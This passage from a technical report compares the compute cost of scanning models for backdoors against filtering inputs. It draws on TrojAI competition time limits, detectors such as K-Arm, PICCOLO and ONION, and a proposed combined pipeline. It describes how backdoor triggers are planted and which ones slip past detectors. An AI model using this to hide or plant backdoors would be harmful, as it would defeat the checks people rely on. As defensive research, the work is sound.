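The service also spends 2,000 GPU-hours processing those prompts, not counting the compute for writing replies. The single-pass filter uses far more compute than the scan but adds only 1.6% to prompt processing, so the service can easily run both. Leave-one-out scoring of every input adds 78%, which is much harder to justify.

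### When the model changes often

Each new version of the model needs a new scan, so the break-even number should be compared with the number of inputs processed between updates. If the service above updates its model every week, each version processes 70 million inputs, and a one-hour scan still takes less compute than single-pass filtering. If it updates daily, the scan takes one GPU-hour a day, compared with about 20 minutes for the single-pass filter and 17 hours for leave-one-out scoring.

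If the service fine-tunes a separate copy for each of 1,000 customers, it has more models to scan but no more inputs to filter. Each copy processes 10,000 inputs a day, so it would have to stay unchanged for eight years before single-pass filtering used as much compute as its scan.

A defender who skips the scan after a small update, or searches only the targets that looked suspicious last time, could miss a new backdoor, because fine-tuning can add one with any target. Training the update in-house does not remove this risk. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that developers cannot check all the data a modern model needs, and some of it comes from the open internet, where others can poison it.

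The filter needs little or no work when the model changes, but the defender may have to reset the filter's threshold when the type of input changes, for example from film reviews to code.

### How TrojAI's time limits shaped its results

Published scanning times partly reflect the time limits researchers worked under. In TrojAI's early rounds, a scanner had a fixed time to finish the whole test set. Shen and colleagues report in their K-Arm paper that the first round allowed 24 hours for 100 models, or 864 seconds per model. The second round allowed 24 hours for 144 models, and the third and fourth each allowed 48 hours for 288, so all three allowed 600 seconds per model.

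The sources disagree about the third round's time limit. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020) announced a limit of 36 hours, or 450 seconds per model. ABS, the scanner that selects suspicious neurons, averaged 599 seconds per model on that round's test server. At that rate, scanning all 288 models takes 47.9 hours, so the organizers had probably extended the limit to 48 hours before ABS ran.

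NIST, the US standards institute that ran the test server, later set time limits for each model. The limit was 15 minutes per model in a round with three text tasks (*nlp-summary-jan2022*) and 30 minutes for each of 12 test models based on Llama 2 7B (*llm-pretrain-apr2024*). A later round allowed an hour for each of 21 models with about 2 or 8 billion parameters (*mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*), but its participants had to repair models rather than detect backdoors.

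| Round | Task | Test models | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 100 | 864 s |
| 2 | Image classification | 144 | 600 s |
| 3 and 4 | Image classification | 288 each | 600 s |
| 9 | Three text tasks | about 420 | 900 s |
| April 2024 | Language models, detection | 12 | 1,800 s |
| October 2024 | Language models, repair | 21 | 3,600 s |

Pre-selection missed the backdoor in the 14-label model described earlier because of the 600-second limit. Shen and colleagues had time to finish only five of the labels, and the real target was not among them. With a longer limit, they could have kept the target label, and the same method might have found the backdoor.

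A scanner can average less than the time limit in the laboratory and still exceed it in testing. Neural Cleanse averaged 624 seconds on the first round's training models, well under the 864-second limit, but it timed out on the test server. The server had a different graphics card, and its test set included colour-filter triggers that the laboratory comparison left out.

For language models, a 30-minute limit rules out a separate trigger search for every token. One search on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 200 steps on 20 prompts of 30 tokens, takes about 34 seconds at 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a scanner could finish only 53 of the 32,000 searches. BAIT took 290 seconds on models of this type, although its hardware may have been different.

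The April 2024 round also suited quick scans. Its backdoors responded to a fixed phrase with a fixed text, which the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* says made them easier to detect. Given the word "mercury", for example, a backdoored model would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". A scanner that does well on such models in 30 minutes may fail on a backdoor that produces a kind of behaviour rather than a fixed text. The round had only six backdoored and six clean test models, so its estimate of accuracy is very rough.

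A time limit in seconds does not fix the number of operations a scan can run. The test server started with V100 cards and later moved to A100s, which can do more work in the same time. It also blocked internet access during a scan, so a method that needed a second language model as a judge had to include that model and fit it on the same card.

### Checking a published comparison

Before using a published comparison of costs, a reader should check that:

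1. All the methods ran on the same hardware, or the authors compare operation counts.
2. The authors report timeouts as timeouts.
3. Each time per model comes with the number of labels or targets searched.
4. The cost includes tuning runs and any reference models that the method needs.
5. The accuracy and the time come from the same version of the method.

Shen and colleagues control well for differences in hardware. They timed K-Arm and the methods they compared it with on one type of card, used the same batch size for most of the methods that optimize triggers, and listed the test server's times separately. They also gave Neural Cleanse, pre-selection and K-Arm the same stopping condition, so that none of the three could look faster just because it was set to stop sooner.

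Their paper marks Neural Cleanse's unfinished scans as "T/O" or as taking more than 30,000 seconds. Averaging in a timeout as if it were a finished scan can leave out most of the running time. If nine scans take 100 seconds each and the tenth is stopped at a 600-second limit, the average is 150 seconds. If the tenth would have needed 6,000 seconds to finish, the true average is 690 seconds. Excluding the tenth scan lowers the average further, to 100 seconds.

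The scan time per model is of little use without the number of searches it covers. For a language model, a paper should state how many first tokens, fixed texts or behaviours the scanner tested.

Some methods use nearly all their compute to train the detector. ULP, which Shen and colleagues also tested, trains a classifier to recognize backdoored models from their outputs on a set of learned input patterns. It took 0.1 seconds per model in TrojAI's first round, compared with 290 seconds for K-Arm, but it had to be trained on 500 reference models first. If each reference model takes an hour to train, ULP must scan about 6,200 models before its total compute time falls below K-Arm's. It was also less accurate, with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.91 for K-Arm. Shen and colleagues could not use ULP in later rounds because it does not work across the different model architectures they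 included.

Some of the reference models trained for a scan also go unused. TrojAI's organizers released 19,264 models and had another 28,235 left over, which were either not accurate enough or surplus to the experiment. A budget that counts only the models kept could therefore leave out more than half of the training.

Tuning can also take more compute than the scan. For the gradient version of CSO-LLM, testing just one penalty weight brings the total compute to 21 times that of the scan alone, which raises the break-even number of inputs by the same factor. If the defender can reuse the setting for several similar models, the tuning compute should be divided among them.

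Repeated attempts on a test server are also a form of tuning. The main table in NIST's *Results* shows each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. The running time beside it excludes earlier attempts. NIST warns that the results apply only to the dataset tested and do not measure a detector's general quality.

Accuracy and time should come from the same version of a method, but papers sometimes take the best figure for each from different versions. Shen and colleagues claim that the "best K-Arm methods" beat the rivals' best AUROC in the second round by 27 percentage points and were 10.8 times faster than the fastest rival. The accuracy figure comes from the version with the symmetry check, which took 341 seconds and judged 89% of models correctly. The speedup comes from omitting the check, which cut the time to 141 seconds but lowered the share judged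 correctly to 75%. With the check, K-Arm was 4.5 times faster than the fastest rival. In the third and fourth rounds, it was 4.9 and 2.6 times faster with the check, compared with the claimed 8.6 and 4.8.

A paper that compares a scan with a filter should state how many inputs it assumes and how long they are. As the break-even table shows, input length alone can change the break-even point by a factor of 40 for a single pass and 1,600 for leave-one-out scoring.

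### Why equal cost does not make the defences interchangeable

At the break-even point, the scan has judged one model and the filter has judged 29 million inputs, so neither can replace the other.

Their false alarms also have different consequences. A scanner can wrongly reject a version only once, while a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs will flag 290,000 of them by the break-even point. Checking each one for ten seconds would take a person about 800 hours, compared with one GPU-hour of computation. The service could avoid this work by rejecting flagged inputs automatically, but it would refuse 290,000 legitimate requests.

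The benefit of a second defence depends on the trigger. PICCOLO missed 42% to 47% of backdoored models whose trigger words were outside its 7,000-word dictionary, while ONION let through only 3% to 8% of rare-word triggers in reviews. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 1% to 4% of such triggers would get past both. This is a rough estimate because the rates come from different models and texts. When the trigger is an ordinary sentence, ONION adds almost nothing and the defender relies on the scan.

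### Filtering every input and scanning when needed

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* recommends combining several safeguards, including checks on a model's origin, filtering while it runs and monitoring for unusual behaviour. For a text service, a defender could combine scanning and filtering as follows:

1. Scan each new version before putting it into service.
2. Score every input in a single pass, and use leave-one-out scoring only on inputs above the threshold.
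3. Record the suspicious words together with the model's outputs. Raise an alarm if the same word or phrase recurs and the outputs have something unusual in common.
4. Insert the suspicious text into clean prompts and compare the outputs with and without it.
5. If the result is unclear, run trigger inversion for the output that raised the alarm.

If the first pass flags 1% of inputs, leave-one-out scoring adds 50% to the first pass's compute. For the service with 10 million inputs a day, the filter then uses about 47 GPU-hours over 90 days. Three one-hour scans, one at adoption and two after monthly updates, bring the total to about 50 GPU-hours, or 2.5% of the compute for processing prompts. Measured times could be ten or more times higher if the small scoring model leaves the hardware mostly idle.

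One flagged input is not enough to justify a full scan. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this service would flag 100,000 clean inputs a day, and running a full scan for each would take 100,000 GPU-hours in total. Flagged inputs that share a phrase and produce the same output are much rarer, though they can still be innocent, as when many users paste the same form into their messages.

A genuine alarm gives the defender a possible trigger and a possible target, so the next step takes much less compute than an ordinary scan. Running 20 clean prompts of 50 tokens each, with and without the suspicious text, takes about 3.2 × 10¹³ operations on an 8-billion-parameter model. That is a third of a second at 10¹⁴ operations per second, plus the time to generate the replies. If the filter has flagged only part of the trigger, a search for one suspected target token takes about 38 seconds, compared with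 57 days for the whole vocabulary.

A negative result at this stage does not clear the model, because the trigger might need another word or a particular position. If the result is positive, the defender can replace the model or try to repair it. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, repair always reduces accuracy on clean inputs and may make the backdoor work less often without removing it. A repaired model is a new version, so the defender has to scan it again before returning it to service.
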